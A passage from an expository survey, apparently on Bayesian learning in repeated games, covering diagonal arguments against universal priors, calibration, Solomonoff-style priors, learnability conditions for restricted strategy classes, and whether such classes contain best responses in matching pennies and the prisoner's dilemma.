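| All computable strategies | Yes | Yes | No |
| H with probability q in round 1, then copying | No | Yes | Yes |
| H with a fixed probability q in every round | No | No | No |
| All strategies | No | No | No |

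Hutter points out that it matters for prediction whether the average can be computed, while its membership in the class does not matter in itself. For the class of computable strategies, the two conditions are equivalent, because a computable belief would itself be a computable strategy. To show that this class has no dominant element, we have to show that no computable belief dominates all its members.

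The least-likely-action proof nearly gives a computable π already. If a program can compute ζ's forecasts, another program can presumably find the less likely action and play it. The difficulty is with ties, because a program can only approximate the forecasts. If both are exactly 1/2, no finite precision will confirm it, so a program that keeps computing until it identifies the less likely action might never stop.

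Hutter's proof avoids this by allowing a margin of error. In each round, the program approximates both forecasts to within 0.1 and plays the action with the lower approximation, or H if the approximations are equal. The approximations are ordinary fractions, so the comparison always finishes. The program may pick the action with the higher forecast, but only when the two forecasts are close. If it plays H, the approximation for H was no higher than the one for T, so the true forecast for H exceeds the one for T by at most 0.2. Since the two forecasts add up to 1, the forecast for H is at most 0.6.

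The belief ζ therefore gives the program's first t moves a probability of at most 0.6^t, while the program's own strategy gives them probability 1. A constant of one in a million now fails at round 28 instead of round 20, and every other positive constant fails eventually. Any margin below 1/2 would work. So every computable belief fails to dominate some computable pure strategy. The weighted average of all computable strategies does dominate them, which means no program can compute it.

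*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) traces this argument to Hilary Putnam, who used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal measure of confirmation. The paper also explains how Leonid Levin avoided the diagonal argument by enlarging the class to one that does contain an element dominating all the others. Levin allowed distributions for which a program can only produce better and better lower bounds on each probability, with no way to compute how close they are. To find the less likely action, a program would need upper bounds as well, so the diagonal construction no longer produces a member of the class.

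However, some members of this class are not strategies, because their probabilities for the next move can add up to less than 1, as though the opponent might stop playing. Hutter shows that rescaling the dominant element so that its probabilities add up to 1 preserves domination. The result is a proper belief, but a program can approximate its probabilities only in the limit, with no bound on the error at any stage. The diagonal argument applies again here and shows that no belief that a program can approximate in the limit dominates all the others of that kind. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of proper strategies that includes every computable one and has a dominant element, but they need a special kind of randomising oracle.

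## Can a prior over all strategies at least predict the next move?

A player with a uniform prior over q learns to forecast any opponent who plays H with a fixed probability q, even though this belief dominates none of those opponents' strategies. So the lack of a dominating belief doesn't rule out that some prior over all strategies could lead to accurate forecasts of the next move.

### The uniform prior over pure strategies

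Under a uniform prior over pure strategies, it is as if the opponent tossed a fair coin before the game to choose a move for every possible history, so past moves don't help predict future ones. We can check this by counting in a three-round game, where the opponent has 2,097,152 pure strategies. If the opponent plays H in the first two rounds, 524,288 strategies remain possible, and exactly half of these play H in round 3. The remaining strategies split evenly after any other history too.

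Kalai and Lehrer use this belief as an example of how learning can fail. In the endless game, the player makes the same forecasts as someone certain that the opponent tosses a fair coin every round. The player therefore never learns to expect H, even from an opponent who always plays it.

In matching pennies, a player with the uniform prior can lose every round and never see a reason to switch. The player and the opponent each choose H or T. If the choices match, the player earns 1 and the opponent earns 0, and if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. Under the uniform prior, H and T both have an expected payoff of 0.5 after every history, so every strategy is a best response, including always playing T. Against an opponent who always plays H, a player who always plays T earns nothing, yet still expects 0.5 from the next round after a thousand straight losses. With δ = 0.9, this player expects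 a discounted total of 5 but gets 0, while always playing H would earn 10.

The player updates correctly throughout. Each move rules out strategies that held half the remaining probability, but this never changes the next forecast. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that updating a prior need not make a player better at forecasting.

### Why covering every finite history is not enough

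If a prior gives every finite history positive probability, Bayes's rule always produces a forecast, but the forecast may be poor. The uniform priors over q and over pure strategies both meet this condition. After ten H's in a row, the first gives another H a probability of 11/12, while the second gives it 1/2.

Statisticians have met a similar problem with consistency, the property that a posterior converges to the truth as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman discuss it in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986). For a coin of unknown bias, the posterior is consistent if the prior gives positive probability to every interval around the true bias. The corresponding condition is too weak for a die with infinitely many faces. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior converges to a different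 distribution.

In a repeated game, even consistency does not ensure good forecasts. Suppose the player has a uniform prior over fixed sequences of moves. After t rounds, the player knows the first t terms of the opponent's sequence, so the posterior converges to the right sequence. But the known terms don't help the player predict the next move, because under a uniform prior every possible next move is still equally likely.

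A player never meets the same history twice, because every round makes the history longer. The player can therefore learn from experience only if the prior links what the opponent does after different histories. The uniform prior over pure strategies has no such link, unlike the uniform prior over q, which makes the chance of H the same after every history.

### An opponent for every forecasting rule

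Other priors link histories in other ways, but Nachbar showed that none of them works against every opponent. The argument covers any forecasting rule, whether or not it comes from a prior. A forecasting rule is any function that gives probabilities for the opponent's next action after every history.

The opposing strategy, taken from the proof that no belief dominates every strategy, always plays the action with the lower forecast probability, or H in a tie. That action has a true probability of 1 and a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

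This conclusion is stronger than the failure of domination. Domination can fail even as the forecasts become accurate, because small discrepancies accumulate over many rounds. Against the opposing strategy, every forecast is badly wrong. If the opponent has |A| actions, the opposing strategy can always choose one with a forecast probability of at most 1/|A|. The forecast for that action is then wrong by at least 1 − 1/|A|, which increases with the number of actions and is 2/3 for three actions.

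Prediction fails because, for every forecasting rule, the class of all strategies contains one that does the opposite of what the rule forecasts. Nachbar's informal explanation is that a player has only countably many finite histories to learn from, while the opponent has uncountably many ways to continue. This cannot be the whole reason, because a player can learn to forecast any strategy that plays H with a fixed probability, even though there are uncountably many such strategies.

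No computable rule learns to forecast every computable opponent, even though there are only countably many of them. If a program computes the forecasts, another program can approximate them to within 0.1, as in Hutter's proof, and always play an action whose forecast probability is at most 0.6. The error is then at least 0.4 in every round. An uncomputable prior with positive weight on each computable opponent does learn to forecast them all.

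### Laplace's rule against an alternating opponent

Laplace's rule, the forecast (k + 1)/(n + 2), follows from a uniform prior over q. It is also a version of fictitious play, a 1951 model in which players forecast from the frequencies of their opponent's past actions. In *Belief Learning*, a survey of such models, the uniform prior corresponds to an initial forecast of 1/2 with the weight of two rounds of observation.

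As we saw, the opposing strategy for this rule simply alternates between H and T. The errors are as follows.

| Round | Forecast of H | Opponent's move | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | H | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | T | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | H | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | T | 3/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | H | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | T | 4/7 |
| 100 | 51/101 | T | 51/101 |

The errors in even rounds shrink towards 1/2 but never fall below it.

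In matching pennies, a player who uses this rule plays H in every even round and loses. In odd rounds the player is indifferent between H and T. Choosing H would win those rounds, for an average payoff of 0.5, but a player who breaks ties by choosing T loses every round. Someone who noticed the alternation could win every round.

The rule gets the long-run frequency right, since both the forecasts and the share of H's tend to 1/2. But the opponent played H in every round in which the forecast was exactly 1/2.

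### Forecasters who expect to be right

That pattern is a failure of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days with a forecast 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian, whose forecasts all follow from one prior, gives probability 1 to being well calibrated, whatever the prior.

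This leads to a conflict if the forecasts turn out to be miscalibrated, because a forecaster who corrects them for past errors is no longer following the prior. The conflict would disappear if some prior were well calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Dawid doubted that such a prior exists, but did not rule it out. Oakes's one-page note *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) showed that none does.

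Oakes imagined that the probability of rain depends on the day's forecast x. It is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x if x is higher. After a forecast of 0.3, for example, it rains with probability 0.8. Among days with the same forecast, the long-run share of rainy days therefore differs from that forecast, so the forecasts are not calibrated. But some of the errors can be small, since after a forecast of 0.51 it rains with probability 0.49. Nachbar's opposing strategy keeps every error at 1/2 or more.

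Dawid's response, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, appeared in the same journal. *Belief Learning* credits both Oakes and Dawid with the diagonal argument that no belief can learn to forecast every strategy. In Nachbar's summary of Dawid's point, a Bayesian who considers a rich enough set of processes possible ends up with a forecasting rule more complicated than any of them. Under Laplace's rule, for example, every process the player considers possible ignores history, but the player's forecasts depend on it in every round.

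A player with a uniform prior over q can be certain of being well calibrated and still be wrong by at least 1/2 in every round against an opponent who alternates forever. The certainty is consistent with these errors because the player gives that opponent probability 0.

### Allowing for some mistakes

Requiring accurate forecasts in every round from some point on may seem too strict, so Nachbar uses a more lenient standard in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). For any margin η above 0, the forecasts must be within η of the truth in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. A player who forecasts badly only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would meet this standard, even though the bad forecasts never stop. By round 1,024, only 11 forecasts have been bad, about 1 percent of the total.

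No prior meets even this standard against every strategy. Nachbar derives this from a more general theorem about restricted classes, but it also follows directly from the opposing strategy, against which the forecast is never within, say, 0.49 of the truth.

The opponent can defeat the forecast by playing against it only in odd rounds. The forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 in half of all rounds, which is still too many. As with domination, the opponent can follow any fixed sequence in the even rounds, so every forecasting rule fails against uncountably many pure strategies.

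### Does the opponent have to know the forecasts?

A real opponent could play the opposing strategy without seeing the player's forecasts or knowing anything else about the player. The forecasts depend only on the history, which both players see, so once we fix the forecasting rule, the opposing strategy is an ordinary function from histories to actions. For example, someone who alternates between H and T out of habit could defeat Laplace's rule by accident. The argument only needs the strategy to exist in the class, because a prior over all strategies would have to work against every member.

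A more serious objection is that the opponent may have no reason to play this way. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, raises this objection to related strategies in Nachbar's work, which make a player's own strategy a poor choice once the player learns to forecast them. If both players earn 0 when they choose the same action and more when they choose different ones, an opponent who keeps copying the player hurts both. Norman argues that players who optimise and learn would never fall into this pattern, so they do not need to be able to forecast it.

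This does not help in matching pennies. The opposing strategy wins every round in which the player chooses the action the forecast favours, so an opponent who had worked out the player's rule would want to play that strategy. Norman accepts that the difficulty remains in this game.

How much the objection matters depends on what the prior is for. A prior meant to explain how players reach an equilibrium may only need to forecast the play that results when they optimise. But a player who wants to rule nothing out cannot assume that the opponent is optimising.

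### How typical is failure?

Every rule fails against some opponent, but this does not mean that failure is likely. Nachbar makes no claim about how likely it is, because that would require adding an objective probability distribution to the model, and Nachbar regards adding one as a way of assuming some coordination between the players in advance.

The answer depends on how we draw the opponent's strategy. If we draw it uniformly from all pure strategies, each move is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so any forecast has at least an even chance of being wrong by 1/2 or more. With probability 1, errors of this size occur in at least half of all rounds in the long run, so every forecasting rule fails even by the lenient standard. The player loses nothing by this failure in matching pennies, though, because no strategy can average more than 0.5 against such an opponent. If we draw a computable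 strategy instead, a prior that puts positive weight on every computable strategy succeeds with probability 1.

In 1965 Freedman used topology to ask a similar question about the die with infinitely many faces. A set is nowhere dense if every region of the space contains a smaller region that the set misses. A set is of the first category if countably many nowhere dense sets cover it, which is one sense in which a set can be small. Diaconis and Freedman explain that the pairs of a prior and a true distribution for which the posterior converges to the truth form a set of the first category, so in this sense most priors fail for most true distributions.

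A result similar to Freedman's theorem on independent rolls of a die holds for pure strategies. For a fixed forecasting rule and fixed moves by the player, the set of strategies against which the rule's error stays below 1/2 after round N is nowhere dense, because any finite list of conditions on a strategy still allows it to do the opposite of the forecast in some later round. Every pure strategy that the rule learns to forecast belongs to such a set for some N, so the strategies it learns to forecast form a set of the first category.

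However, topological size is a poor guide to probability. The sequences in which the share of H's converges to 1/2 are also of the first category, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* discusses an argument against Bayesianism that relies on this contrast. The paper defines a "failure set" for each hypothesis, the set of sequences on which a Bayesian never converges to the truth about it. Bayesians always give this set probability 0, but the argument is based on its topological size.

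The die also differs from the game because some priors for the die succeed for every true distribution, while no prior over strategies gives next-move forecasts that succeed for every true strategy. To draw a distribution from one such prior for the die, we break a random share off a stick of length 1 for the first face, then a random share of what is left for the second, and so on, and use the lengths as the probabilities of the faces. The posterior from this prior converges to the true distribution, whatever it is.

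Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, drew the beliefs at random instead. If two people with randomly drawn priors watch an endless sequence of 0's and 1's, then with probability one they have no chance of coming to agree about the next digit. Likewise, with probability one, a single such person has no chance of learning the true probabilities, provided that these make every finite sequence possible.

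Miller and Sanchirico's proof treats a belief as a list with one forecast for each finite history, so drawing a belief means drawing every forecast on the list. Their result holds for any method of random drawing in which the forecasts along each sequence do not keep clustering around particular values. It also holds if forecasts in distant rounds are nearly independent and continue to vary from one draw to the next.

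In one example, each person in a population is certain that every term has the same fixed probability of being a 1, and these probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across the population. If the true probability is 1/4, the chance of drawing someone who believes it is exactly 1/4 is zero. In another example, a separate coin toss for each history decides whether a person's forecast probability that the next term is a 1 will be 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the true probability is always one of these two numbers, the person picks the wrong one about half the time, so their forecasts keep being off by 1/3 no matter how long the sequence runs.

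Nobody in the first population learns from experience, and in the second, past terms don't help predict anyone's next forecast. If everyone instead uses a version of Laplace's rule, (k + a)/(n + a + b), with their own positive constants a and b, their forecasts get closer together as the sequence continues, whatever the constants are. The forecasts then cluster around a single value and stop varying, so neither of the theorem's conditions holds. The theorem therefore shows that agreement is rare among beliefs without a common structure, but it doesn't cover populations whose members learn in similar ways.

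Miller and Sanchirico acknowledge that the draw must be restricted in some way, since people who share a prior agree from the start. They conclude that a theory of learning has to make substantive assumptions about what people believe, ideally based on experiments.

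## Which restricted classes have a prior that learns?

No prior learns to forecast every strategy, so a player who wants to learn has to leave some out. The simplest way is to consider only a countable class and give every strategy in it positive weight. Such a prior learns to forecast every strategy in the class, and the weights limit how much the player can lose before learning.

### The cost of a small weight

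We can score a forecast by its log loss, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the move that followed. A forecast of 1 costs nothing, a forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, and a forecast of 1/4 costs two. If the prior gives strategy π a weight of w, the resulting belief ζ dominates π with c = w. Taking logarithms, we get

total loss of ζ ≤ total loss of π + log₂(1/w).

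The bound holds for every run, however long it is and whatever the player does.

Suppose w is 1/1000, so that log₂(1/w) is about 9.97. If the opponent uses π and π is pure, π has no loss, and the player's total loss over the infinite game stays below 10 bits. The player can therefore give the opponent's actual move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most 9 rounds, and 0.9 or less in at most 65. If w is one in a million, these limits rise only to 19 and 131. However, the bound doesn't limit when the bad forecasts come. An opponent may imitate a strategy with a larger weight for a million rounds before doing anything different.

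If π randomises, the bound limits the expected extra loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected sum of squared errors in the player's forecasts of H is then at most ln(1/w)/2, which is 3.45 for a weight of 1/1000. The expected number of rounds with an error of 0.1 or more is therefore at most 345. With probability 1 the sum is finite, so the errors shrink to zero.

### Memory, automata and programs

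Three countable classes of pure strategies come up often in work on repeated games, and each contains the one before it.

| Class | A strategy in the class | A strategy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Copy the player's last move | Play H until the player has played T twice, then T forever |
| Finite automata | Play H until the player has played T twice, then T forever | Play the action that the player has used more often so far |
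| Computable strategies | Play the action that the player has used more often so far | Always play the action that a given prior over all computable strategies considers less likely |

A strategy with bounded memory depends only on the last k rounds, for some fixed k. With two actions each and k = 2, there are 21 possible records of up to two rounds, so there are 2^21 pure strategies. Under a uniform prior over these, the total loss is at most 21 bits. But no fixed k covers an opponent who waits for a second T, because the first may be arbitrarily far in the past.

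A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as play goes on. With three states, it can count to two. But an opponent that compares how often the player has used H and T needs a counter that can grow without limit, so it can be a program but not a finite automaton.

For computable strategies, the usual prior gives shorter programs more weight, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. If a program of 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^(−1000), the player's total loss against it is at most 1,000 bits. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts converge to the correct ones on every computable sequence. A prior with positive weight on all computable strategies meets this standard, but it may fail against an uncomputable strategy, such as the one in the last row of the table.

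It matters that the prior is over strategies rather than over whole sequences of play. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a sequence, constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which every even-numbered term repeats the term before it. Solomonoff's predictor dominates every computable distribution over whole sequences, yet it fails to learn this pattern. The probability it assigns to the repeated term infinitely often falls below some fixed number less than 1. The odd-numbered terms cannot follow a computable rule, because the predictor would then learn the entire sequence.

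In a game, the odd-numbered terms could be the player's moves and the even-numbered terms those of an opponent who copies them. A prior over strategies predicts only the opponent's moves, given the player's. If it gives the copying strategy any positive weight, the log-loss bound applies, however irregular the player's moves are.

### An unknown frequency

An uncountable class can also be learnable. One example is the class of opponents who play H with a fixed probability q, given a uniform prior over q. After 70 H's in 100 rounds, the posterior density of q is proportional to q^70 (1 − q)^30. The player's forecast of H is the mean of this density, 71/102, or about 0.696.

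The forecasts converge to q even though the player always gives q itself probability zero. The posterior concentrates in ever smaller intervals around q, and coins with nearly the same bias have nearly the same chance of landing H next time, so predicting the next move only requires a bias close to q.

Absolute continuity fails because a close estimate of q is not enough to predict the distant future accurately. Suppose that q is 0.7 and the player, after those 100 rounds, estimates the probability that the share of H's over the next million rounds will be between 0.699 and 0.701. The true probability is about 97 percent, but the player's estimate is less than 2 percent because the posterior still spreads over values of q several hundredths away from 0.7. More data will narrow the posterior, but a longer horizon and a narrower range will always produce the same disagreement.

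Log loss measures how far this belief is from domination. Under the uniform prior, each number of H's in n rounds, from 0 to n, has probability 1/(n + 1). A coin gives the actual number a probability of at most 1. Given that number, the belief and the coin both treat all orders as equally likely. So the belief gives every run at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any coin does, and its extra loss is at most log₂(n + 1). The table shows the case where 70 percent of the moves are H.

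| Rounds | Forecast of H | Believed probability of the run, relative to any coin | Extra loss in bits | Extra loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | at least 1/11 | at most 3.5 | at most 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.696 | at least 1/101 | at most 6.7 | at most 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.6996 | at least 1/1,001 | at most 10.0 | at most 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.69996 | at least 1/10,001 | at most 13.3 | at most 0.0013 |

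If the prior had a grain of truth, the total extra loss would stay below a fixed limit. Here the limit grows with the number of rounds, but slowly enough that the average extra loss per round approaches zero.

Ryabko shows that a countable prior also works on average. Suppose the prior puts positive weight on every rational q, and the true value is the irrational number 1/√2, or about 0.7071. Forecasting with 7/10 loses about 0.00017 bits per round more than forecasting with the true value, and forecasting with 17/24 loses about 0.000005 more. After n rounds, the player's average extra loss is at most the extra loss of either rational plus log₂(1/w)/n, where w is the prior's weight on that rational. Since there are rationals as close to the true value as we like, the average extra loss tends to zero.

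The same method works for opponents whose probabilities depend on the last k rounds. The player keeps a separate count for each possible record of those rounds, and a prior over k covers every length of memory. Boris Ryabko showed in 1988 that such a mixture also predicts every stationary process, one whose statistics do not change over time. For that larger class, though, the forecasts become accurate only on average and may be poor in some rounds.

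### Classes with finitely many parameters

Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky generalised the coin example in 1996. Their condition is weaker than absolute continuity, as Miller and Sanchirico point out in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*. Nachbar explains that, for games, it implies that a class of strategies is learnable by the lenient standard, which allows bad forecasts in a vanishing share of rounds, if finitely many numbers describe each strategy and a small change in these numbers changes the strategy only slightly. This means that, after every history the strategy allows, the probability of each action changes by only a small fraction of itself.

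To see why this is enough, suppose the prior puts total weight w on strategies within 1 percent of the true one. The player then gives any run of n rounds at least w × 0.99^n times its true probability. The average extra loss per round is therefore at most log₂(1/w)/n + 0.0145 bits, and a margin smaller than 1 percent can make the second term as small as we like.

This argument would fail if closeness were measured by an absolute margin. A strategy that never plays H is always within 0.001 of one that plays H with probability 0.001, but the first strategy gives probability zero to every run that contains an H. In 2003, Nachbar wrote that it was unknown whether closeness in this absolute sense would be enough. Nachbar also conjectured that a prior with a positive density over a closed set of parameters would learn to forecast accurately in every round from some point on, as the uniform prior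 over q does.

### A countable list of rules

*Merging with a set of probability measures* (Noguchi, 2015) gives an exact condition for next-move learning. It uses Noguchi's "conditioning rules", each of which sorts all finite histories into finitely many groups. One rule might group histories by the outcome of the last round, and another by whether the number of rounds so far is odd or even. A strategy follows a rule to within ε if its probabilities for the next move differ by at most ε between any two histories in the same group.

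By Noguchi's theorem, a class is learnable exactly when a single countable list of rules covers every member. The list covers a strategy if, for every ε above 0, the strategy follows some rule on the list to within ε from some round on, with probability 1. A rule sorts histories into groups but doesn't specify the probabilities in each group, so one rule can cover uncountably many strategies. For example, the rule that puts all histories in one group covers every coin, whatever its bias.

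Each strategy has its own countable list, which we can build by grouping histories according to the strategy's probabilities, rounded more and more finely, but no countable list covers all strategies.

A learnable class must have such a list because any prior that learns the class provides one. Each rule groups histories by the prior's forecast of H, the first in steps of 0.1, the next in steps of 0.01, and so on. If the forecasts become accurate against a strategy, histories with nearly the same forecast must eventually have nearly the same true probability of H, so the strategy eventually follows these rules.

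Noguchi builds a prior from observed frequencies. The player starts with a coarse grouping rule and forecasts from the share of H's in each group. After enough observations in a group, the player switches to a finer rule there. If the true probability of H is constant within a group, the chance that the observed share is off by ε or more after n observations is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3 percent after 1,000 observations and 0.01 percent after 2,000. Because the bound falls so quickly, the player can wait long enough before each switch that, with probability 1, large errors eventually stop.

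One prior of this kind learns every strategy whose rules a program can apply. These strategies include all computable pure strategies, every strategy of flipping a coin with a fixed bias (even if the bias is not computable), and every finite automaton that randomises in each state, whatever the probabilities. The existence of such a prior does not settle whether the class also contains best responses.

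The theorem also answers Nachbar's question about absolute margins, at least on whether some prior works. Suppose a class contains countably many strategies such that, for any absolute margin, every other strategy in the class is within that margin of one of them. The rules for those countably many strategies then cover the whole class, so some prior learns to forecast every member accurately in every round from some point on. The theorem does not settle the conjecture that every prior with a positive density would do the same.

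In a game, what a player can learn may depend on how the player behaves. In a version of Noguchi's example, if the player opens with ten H's, the opponent tosses a fair coin for every move from round 11 on. Otherwise, the opponent may do anything. A player who opens with ten H's can easily learn to forecast every such opponent, but no prior lets a player who opens differently do so. Noguchi therefore states the theorem for games in terms of which opposing strategies a player can learn to forecast when using each of their own strategies.

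### When a countable prior is as good as any

Ryabko's theorems describe what kind of prior to look for. They concern sequences of observations, so they apply to a game once we fix the player's moves. If some predictor has an expected extra loss per round that tends to zero for every member of a class, then so does some prior with weight on only countably many members. This holds even if the class is uncountable and can't be described with a few parameters.

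Whether a player learns can depend on the prior's weights as well as on which strategies it covers. Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate forever, but one player's prior covers only the trigger strategies g_t with t finite, each of which eventually defects. If g_t has weight 2^(−t−1), the player expects a defection in the next round with probability 1/2, however long cooperation has lasted. If g_t has weight 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) instead, that probability is 1/(n + 2) after n cooperative rounds, which falls to 1 percent after 98 rounds. Both priors put positive weight on the same strategies and give endless cooperation probability zero, but only with the second does the player learn to expect continued cooperation. Ryabko uses a similar example to show that the weights matter for next-move forecasts in a way they don't when absolute continuity holds.

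*Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) extended the result to any class and any number of rounds. For every predictor, there is a prior over countably many members of the class whose total loss after n rounds exceeds the predictor's by at most order log n, whichever member is the true one. This holds even if the class cannot be learned. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) had already shown that a countable prior achieves the best possible worst-case average loss for any class. For the class of all strategies with two actions, that loss is one bit per round, the same as treating every move as a fair coin toss. A countable prior is therefore as good as any other for this class by the worst-case standard, even though it does not learn.

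### Finitely many errors

Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, considers a learner who names the next outcome instead of giving probabilities. Nature chooses a true hypothesis from a class and then presents situations in any order. In each situation, the learner predicts one of two outcomes and then sees the outcome that the hypothesis prescribes. Lu asks when the learner can keep the number of errors below a finite limit that depends only on the true hypothesis.

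The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of errors that Nature can force on any learner by choosing the answers as the game proceeds, provided that some member of the class fits them all. Lu proved that a limit of the required kind exists exactly when the class is a countable union of classes, each with finite Littlestone dimension.

To learn such a union, we number its parts and assign each part its own best learner. In every round, we follow the learner with the smallest sum of its number and its errors so far. If the truth lies in part k, which has dimension d, this method makes at most (d + k)² errors.

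An uncountable class can meet Lu's condition. Suppose a seller accepts only an offer of exactly c, where c is any real number between 0 and 1. A buyer who always predicts rejection until the first acceptance makes at most one error, since that acceptance reveals c. But if the seller accepts every offer of at least c, the class does not meet the condition. Nature can keep choosing offers between the highest rejected one and the lowest accepted one, and make every prediction wrong. If c must be rational, the class is countable and a buyer can again learn with only finitely many errors.

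Lu left open the question of when a learner can make only finitely many errors if the number of errors need not have a bound that depends only on the true hypothesis. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) settled this with a condition on how we can order finite records of observations. It also gives an uncountable class for which some learner always makes finitely many errors, but no learner has an error bound that depends only on the true hypothesis.

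These results do not require the learner to be a computer program. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) studies which classes a program can learn with only finitely many errors. Countability is not enough for this, because the class of computable strategies is countable but no program learns to forecast all of them.

### What countability decides

A repeated game with finitely many actions has only countably many histories, and Lu's condition then reduces to countability. To see why, suppose the learner goes through all the histories in a fixed order and predicts the strategy's move after each. The strategy does what the learner predicts except where the learner errs, so we can reconstruct it from the list of errors. Because there are only countably many finite lists, the learner can handle only countably many strategies.

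The same argument applies to opponents who ignore history and never randomise. If a player's forecasts of such an opponent become accurate, the action the player considers more likely is wrong in only finitely many rounds. We can reconstruct the opponent's sequence from those rounds, so a class of fixed sequences is learnable exactly when it is countable.

This equivalence holds only if forecasts must be accurate in every round from some point on. Ryabko considers the uncountable class of sequences in which the action T occurs fewer than √n times in the first n rounds, for every n. A player who gives T a probability of 1/(n + 1) in round n loses less than 20,000 bits in the first million rounds, or less than 0.02 bits per round, and the average loss per round tends to zero. But no forecasting rule is accurate in every round from some point on for every sequence in the class, because the opponent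 can choose freely between H and T in rounds 4, 16, 64 and so on.

Countability is also unnecessary for opponents who react to the player, even if they never randomise. Suppose the opponent plays H until the player first plays T. If that happens in round t, the opponent plays b_t in every later round, where b_1, b_2, ... is any infinite sequence of H's and T's. Each sequence defines a different strategy, so there are uncountably many. But a single game uses only one term of the sequence, and a player who always expects the opponent to repeat their last move, starting with H, makes at most one error. Lu's condition fails for this class because Nature could jump from one history to another and test every term, whereas in a game each history extends the one before. Noguchi's condition holds with a single rule that groups histories by the opponent's last move.

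## Why do restricted classes so often exclude the best responses?

A prior that learns to forecast every member of a class may still fail to forecast an opponent outside it. If both players optimise, each plays a best response to some belief, so the class should contain best responses too. A class is closed under best response if it contains a best response to the prior over its members.

The class of all strategies is closed but not learnable, and most learnable classes are not closed. For example, the strategies that play H with a fixed probability q form a learnable class. But in matching pennies, a player with a uniform prior over q should respond to how often the opponent has played H, which no strategy in the class does. Nachbar remarks that two such players each act as if certain they are more sophisticated than the other.

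### Trigger strategies and tit-for-tat

The family of trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma is learnable because it is countable, and it is also closed under best responses. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the family defects forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and each possible decision is itself a trigger strategy.

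Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat breaks this property. As an example, the table compares four plans when δ = 0.9 and the prior puts 3/4 on g_1, which cooperates once and then defects forever, and 1/4 on tit-for-tat.

| Player's plan | Total against g_1 | Total against tit-for-tat | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect (g_0) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Cooperate once, then always defect (g_1) | 12 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
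| Cooperate until the opponent defects (g_∞) | 11.1 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Cooperate, defect, then return to cooperation if the opponent cooperated in round 2 | 12 | 28.5 | 16.1 |

The last plan is the best response. Defecting in round 2 avoids a payoff of 0 against g_1, and the opponent's move in that round reveals which strategy the player faces. Against tit-for-tat, the player cooperates in round 3 while the opponent retaliates, and both cooperate from then on. No member of the class plays this way, because a trigger strategy never returns to cooperation after defecting and tit-for-tat would not have defected in round 2. Tit-for-tat earns the same as g_∞ here.

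The prior in this example leaves out most of the class, but giving the remaining members a little weight would not change the result. All totals lie between 0 and 40, so moving a thousandth of the weight to those members changes each expected total by at most 0.04. The larger class contains a best response to some priors, such as one with nearly all its weight on g_∞, while the trigger family contains a best response to every prior.

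### Three strategies for matching pennies

Nachbar gives an even smaller class that is not closed. It contains three strategies for matching pennies: toss a fair coin in every round, always play H, and always play T. In this version of the game, player 1 wins a round if the actions match and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner earns 1 and the loser earns −1.

Suppose player 1 gives each of the three strategies a weight of 1/3. The opponent's first move eliminates one of the two constant strategies. If that move is H, the probability of "always H" rises to 2/3, and the forecast for another H is 5/6. It rises to 9/10 after two H's and 17/18 after three. If the opponent ever plays both actions, only the coin-tosser remains, and player 1 expects 0 from either action.

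From round 2 onwards, player 1 should therefore repeat the opponent's first move. With δ = 0.9, this plan has an expected total of 6, while every strategy in the class has an expected total of 0. None of the three strategies adapts to what the player learns.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Let h be the weight on "always H" and t the weight on "always T". The best member of the class has an expected total of 10|h − t|. The adaptive plan, which opens with the action that has more weight, earns 18 min(h, t) more, so it is strictly better under every prior that gives all three strategies positive weight.

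If both players adapt in this way, whoever wins round 1 loses every later round. Suppose both open with H, so player 1 wins. Each then expects the other to keep playing H, so player 1 stays with H and player 2 switches to T. Player 1 has now seen both actions and concludes that the opponent is tossing a coin. Both actions then seem equally good, so player 1 has no reason to stop playing H and keeps losing.

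This is very different from the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin in every round and each pair of actions occurs a quarter of the time. If both players tossed coins, each prior would contain a grain of truth. But tossing a coin is a best response only for a player who gives zero weight to both constant strategies, so both players would have to hold equilibrium beliefs before the game began.

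The failure can also occur when the players' interests align. Suppose both earn 1 when their actions match and −1 when they differ. If they open with different actions, each may adopt the other's opening move, so they swap actions and never match.

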